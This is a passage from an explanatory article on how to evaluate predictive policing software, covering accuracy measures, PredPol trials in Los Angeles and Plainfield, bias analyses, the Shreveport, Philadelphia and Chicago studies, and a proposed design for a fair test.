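Map A is the better forecast, but using map B prevents three times as many burglaries with a quarter of the stops. This could be because map A's cells are full of apartment blocks, where burglars work out of sight of the street.

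Scoring the maps while police use them would make map A look even better. Its cells would still have 19 burglaries, while map B's would have nine because patrols there had prevented some. Researchers can avoid this problem with a *silent test*, in which the software makes predictions that officers never see.

### Measuring accuracy

The usual measure for place-based systems is the prediction accuracy index (PAI), the accuracy score from the Indianapolis test of equal patrols. Map A captures 20% of burglaries in 2% of the city, so its PAI is 10, while random cells average 1.

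*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) also uses the prediction efficiency index, which divides the number of crimes in the chosen cells by the maximum that the same number of cells could have captured. If the 20 worst cells had 40 burglaries, map A would score 0.5.

Journalists often report the share of predictions that come true, which can make a good forecast look useless. With two shifts a day, map A makes 1,200 predictions a month, of which at most 20 (1.7%) can be right. That is still ten times the 0.17% expected from choosing cells at random. The percentage is low mainly because burglary is rare in any one cell on any one shift.

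PAI scores from different places are hard to compare. In silent tests by Mohler and colleagues, PredPol's model scored 85 in Maidstone, Kent, and 3.5 in the Southwest division of Los Angeles. Maidstone's police district covers 393 square kilometres, much of it countryside, so a model can easily do better there than randomly chosen cells. A fairer test compares the software with a simple map of past crimes, using the same area and dates.

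### Plainfield's unused predictions

Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, created an almost perfect silent test by accident. They bought PredPol's software but say they never used it to direct patrols. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), from an American news outlet that investigates technology, compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with the city's crime reports. It left out 129 predictions for places where officers happened to go during the shift. Fewer than 100 of the rest matched a reported crime of the right type, place and shift, a success rate below 0.5%. The two main categories did as follows:

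| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes correctly predicted | 20 | 8 |
| Share of predictions that were right | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The Markup's conclusion that the software was only slightly better than throwing darts at a map seems too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so the boxes for these crimes took up roughly 2% of the city at any moment, yet 14% of the crimes happened inside them, about seven times as many as would have fallen in randomly placed boxes. The burglary boxes took up about 3.4% of the city and contained 7% of burglaries, a difference that could be luck.

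Beating randomly chosen boxes is a low standard, though, since officers who knew the city could surely do it. The predictions would also have been hard to use. Only about one in 180 robbery and assault predictions was right, and each covered a shift of more than 11 hours. An officer who spent 20 minutes in each box would have been there during a crime about once in 6,000 visits, so any benefit would have had to come almost entirely from deterrence.

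Geolitica, as PredPol was then called, did not respond to the findings. SoundThinking, which had hired Geolitica's engineers, said it had not bought the code for the prediction model. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that PredPol had earlier warned police in Elgin, Illinois, that the software "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime". That may well explain Plainfield's results, but PredPol still charged the city $20,500 for the first year.

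Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who praised a prediction that came within ten feet of a restaurant robbery. A captain in the same department didn't recognise the incident. Even if the story is true, it is weak evidence of accuracy, because a system that makes 80 predictions a day will produce a few close matches by chance.

### Where PredPol sent police

In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American police and sheriff's departments, which the company had left on an unsecured server. They compared the census areas with the most predictions with each department's whole territory:

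- In 32 of the 38 places, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the population in the most-targeted areas.
- In 27, low-income households were overrepresented there.
- In 28, white residents made up a larger share of the population in the *least*-targeted areas.

The software made a very large number of predictions for some areas. In Jacksonville, Texas, it predicted assaults at one public housing complex 3,276 times in 614 days, or about five times a day. Police made 31 arrests there during that period, four of them for assault or domestic violence.

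PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data erroneous and incomplete. He said Jacksonville had accidentally set up duplicate shifts and that some reports were internal tests for departments that had stopped using the software. The Markup had already removed predictions from outside each department's dates of use, and it kept Jacksonville's because the police there had received them. MacDonald also argued that the software had no demographic data, and that areas received more predictions because their residents reported more crime.

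His last argument could be right for burglary, because the analysis shows who would have faced extra patrols but not whether those residents also suffered more crime. The argument is much weaker for drug offences, which residents rarely report. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions, contrary to the company's guidance.

The analysis also couldn't measure the burden of the predictions, because almost no department would say when officers had followed them. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrests in the predicted areas were no more common on days with a prediction than on days without one.

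### The Los Angeles trial

The main field test of PredPol's model took place in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the software and a human analyst independently chose the same number of boxes, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The officers didn't know there were two kinds of map. Across the three divisions, Mohler and colleagues analysed 249 days with the software's map and 261 with the analyst's.

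The software predicted where crimes would occur better than analysts did. In the silent test in the Southwest division, its boxes captured 4.7% of burglaries and vehicle crimes, against 2.1% for the analyst's. In two Kent districts, its boxes captured 9.8% and 6.8% of crimes, against 6.8% and 4.0% for the analysts'.

But the Los Angeles analysts were a weak benchmark, because they tended to follow the latest crimes. A simple map of the past week's crimes would have captured 2.9% of crime in Southwest, more than the analyst did. After 30 days, 62% of the software's boxes were still on the map, compared with 3% of the analyst's. Much of the software's advantage may therefore come from using a year of records. The trial did not include the obvious comparison, a simple map of the past year's crimes.

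The effect on crime is less certain. Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the software's map reduced crime by 7.4%, but that figure compares an average amount of patrol time with none. They calculated it from the relationship between each day's crimes and the minutes officers spent in the boxes. Every 1,000 minutes in the software's boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. Given the margin of error, the reduction could be anywhere from 1% to 14%. The estimated effect for the analysts' boxes was about half as large and not statistically significant.

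Nobody randomised the patrol time, however. Officers visited the boxes when they had time to spare, and they probably had more of it on quiet days. Crime could therefore have been lower on days with more patrols even if the patrols deterred nobody.

Comparing total crime on days with the software's map and days with the analyst's avoids this problem, because the maps were assigned at random. In Foothill, police recorded 346 crimes on 62 days with the software's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the average was 8.7 crimes a day with the software's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. These differences are tiny, but the trial was too small to rule out a benefit of a few per cent.

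The trial is therefore good evidence that the software forecast crime better than these analysts, but weak evidence that switching to it reduced crime. Five of the paper's seven authors held shares in PredPol.

### Arrests during the trial

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, later checked who was arrested during the Los Angeles trial. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between treatment and control days. Total arrests didn't rise in any division.

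Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when officers used the software's map. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the higher crime rate in the software's boxes, since the number of arrests per crime was the same or lower. Even so, residents of those boxes had more arrests nearby.

In the trial, the software didn't noticeably change the racial make-up of arrests compared with the analysts' maps. If those maps already led to biased arrests, the software could have reproduced the bias without affecting this comparison. The study also has no data on stops or searches that didn't end in an arrest, which is where much of the burden on innocent people would appear. Brantingham and colleagues warn that a system using arrests or discretionary offences might do worse. They also concede that the trial's data can't establish that the software reduced crime more than the analysts did.

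### Shreveport: two similar strategies

RAND, an American research institute, evaluated a 2012 experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana. Three randomly chosen police districts received maps forecasting which blocks were at high risk of property crime, along with overtime money for special operations. Three similar districts also ran overtime operations but aimed them at recent hot spots. The forecasts were monthly and used past property crimes, juvenile arrest records and other data, according to *Micro Places*, a summary by the policing research centre CEBCP.

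The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) found no statistical evidence that the programme reduced crime. With only six districts, the experiment could have missed a worthwhile effect. RAND also reports problems with delivery: staff spent a lot of time making the maps by hand, commanders struggled to recruit officers for the operations, and it was hard to agree on a single way of responding to the predictions.

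The forecast may not have added much either. RAND describes the predictions as "actionable" but "not truly predictive". If both groups of districts sent officers to similar blocks, their results would have been similar even with perfect delivery. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also didn't test PredPol's model or compare hot spots policing with ordinary patrols.

### Philadelphia: one forecast, three kinds of patrol

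Ratcliffe and colleagues asked what police should do once they have a forecast. They randomly divided 20 Philadelphia police districts into four groups of five. Every day, HunchLab's software selected three squares per district, each about the size of a city block. In one group, officers heard about the squares at roll-call. The second group also had a marked car that patrolled only the squares and nearby streets, and the third had an unmarked car instead. The last group policed as usual, without seeing the forecasts.

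Over three months, the estimated effects on property crime in and around the squares were:

| Patrol | Change in property crime | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Roll-call only | 11% more | 57% fewer to 175% more |
| Marked car | 31% fewer | 73% fewer to 78% more |
| Unmarked car | 13% more | 57% fewer to 184% more |

The marked car looks best, but all three intervals include the possibility of no effect. There was too little crime to measure the effect precisely, with only 68 property crimes in these areas over three months in the five districts without the forecasts. If a marked car prevented 31% of them, it would stop about four crimes per district over the three months, or one for every 170 hours of patrol. The researchers also estimated a 40% fall in the eight hours after the car left, which would mean more crimes prevented per hour of patrol, but this result wasn't statistically significant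 either.

A second phase tested the same three tactics against violent crime. The estimates pointed towards more violence in all three groups, but the control areas had only 24 violent crimes, so these results mean very little.

Because all the groups used the same kind of forecast, any difference between them would have come from the patrols. The experiment didn't test HunchLab against a simpler map, and it put the software at a disadvantage. Every district had to have three squares, however little crime it had, and the software slightly randomised its choices because officers elsewhere had got bored of visiting the same places. Observers who rode along also found that at least half of the cars were in the target areas for only about three and a half hours of each eight-hour shift.

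Foot patrols may work better than car patrols. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports an experiment in which more time on foot in a hot spot was associated with significantly less violent crime, but more time in a car was not. The extra crime in long-lasting hot spots was also about six times as large as in temporary ones. This favours simple maps of past crime, which find these hot spots easily.

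Police don't have to respond with patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, an analysis showed that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. The Markup reports that community groups used the information to turn some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces.

### Chicago's list and the READI trial

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated an early (2013) version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List. They compared 426 people on the list with similar people who weren't on it. Being on the list made no detectable difference to someone's chance of being shot or killed, but it made them more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

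*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood) suggests that some officers may have used the list as a source of leads for unsolved shootings, and concludes that it wasn't clear how officers should use the predictions. The list therefore seems to have failed to protect people largely because police had no plan for helping those it identified. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. A developer who checked the list only against later arrests could have mistaken its effect on whom police arrested for accurate prediction.

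*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) describes the READI Chicago trial, which started with a plan to help men at high risk of gun violence. The trial randomly offered some of 2,456 such men an 18-month job combined with cognitive behavioural therapy. Some of the 2,456 were identified by a model that predicts shooting victims, while others were referred by outreach workers or were leaving jail or prison. About 55% of those offered a place started the programme.

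The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was an index of three kinds of serious violence. It showed no statistically significant change after 20 months. Arrests for shootings and homicides, one component of the index, fell by 65%, but this wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. Among men referred by outreach workers, a group the researchers had also specified in advance, these arrests fell by 79% and the number of times men were shot or killed fell by 43%. Both results remained significant after the same correction.

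The forecasts and referrals found men in danger. For every 100 men in the comparison group, there were 11 shooting or homicide victimisations in 20 months. It is uncertain whether the programme as a whole protected the men it served, but the results for outreach referrals are promising enough to justify another trial. Outreach workers may have known which men were ready to accept help, which police can't learn from their records.

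### Recent assessments

Recent reviews still rely heavily on these older studies. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026, describes the results of place-based prediction as mixed and urges police to confirm that their tools work. Jorgensen and colleagues write that evaluations of tools such as PredPol have found no evidence that they prevent crime, but the two evaluations they cite, from Shreveport and Chicago, did not test PredPol. The Los Angeles trial did test it, and its result is better described as uncertain.

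Britain's planned crime map will need a better test than a comparison of crime before and after. Its local pilots are supposed to cut "crime metrics" by 30%, but recorded crime tends to fall anyway in places chosen because it was high. Suppose 1,000 areas all have the same underlying rate of two offences a year. By chance, about 53 of them will record five or more in a given year, with an average of 5.4. The next year those 53 areas will average about two again, a fall of 63% without any change in policing. Real hot spots have higher underlying rates than other places, so they would improve less than this, but some of a pilot's 30% cut could still have happened without it.

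### A plan for a fair test

A police force should choose and publish its outcome measures before the test begins. For a system aimed at robbery and burglary, good measures would be calls from the public and hospital records of violent injuries. Unlike arrests, these don't count what officers discover on patrol. The force should also survey victims before and during the test, because patrols may change how often people report crime.

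The first stage should be a silent test of about three months, comparing the software with a simple map of the past year's crime counts. If the software doesn't capture more crime than the simple map, the force can cancel the contract before anyone faces an extra patrol. The force should also check how often the two maps disagree. If they share 15 of their 20 boxes, the software can make a difference only in the other five.

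In the second stage, a random draw should decide each week whether a district uses the software's map, the simple map or ordinary patrols. The Los Angeles trial had no days of ordinary patrol, so it couldn't directly show whether either map was better than no map. Weekly draws would also reduce the chance that one day's patrols affect the next day's result, a problem Mohler and colleagues acknowledge in their own trial. Patrol hours and tactics should be the same for both maps. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* recommends equal effort, as well as checks that officers carry out the plan. Vehicle location data would make those checks easier.

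To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in crime, a test needs about 350 expected crimes in each group, and more if crimes come in clusters. Detecting a 7.4% fall takes about 2,800 per group. A small force could reach these numbers by pooling its results with its neighbours' or measuring crime over larger areas. The test should also last at least a year, since PredPol's early lead in the Baltimore simulation had largely disappeared after 300 days.

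The force should measure the burden on the public as carefully as it measures crime. It should count stops, fruitless searches, uses of force and arrests that lead to no charge, and report them by area and ethnic group, separately for weeks using the software and weeks using the simple map. If the software prevents ten more robberies than the map but leads to 2,000 more fruitless searches, the council can decide whether 200 more fruitless searches for each additional robbery prevented is acceptable.

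Finally, the force should agree in advance when to stop. The thresholds below are only examples:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The software captures no more crime than the simple map in the silent test | Cancel before any patrols |
| Fruitless searches in any group run 50% above their level under the simple map for two months | Stop immediately |
| The final margin of error rules out even a 5% fall in crime compared with the simple map | End the contract |
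| The margin of error includes both no effect and a worthwhile one | Extend the test or cancel, but don't expand the system |

The force shouldn't declare success early just because one month looks good. If analysts check ten times during a test and stop at the first statistically significant result, a useless system has about a 19% chance of passing instead of 5%. Someone outside both the force and the vendor should hold the data and apply the rules. If the system passes, the force can also use the small share of random patrols that helps correct the crime data to check whether the system keeps working, since offenders and officers may change their behaviour after the test.
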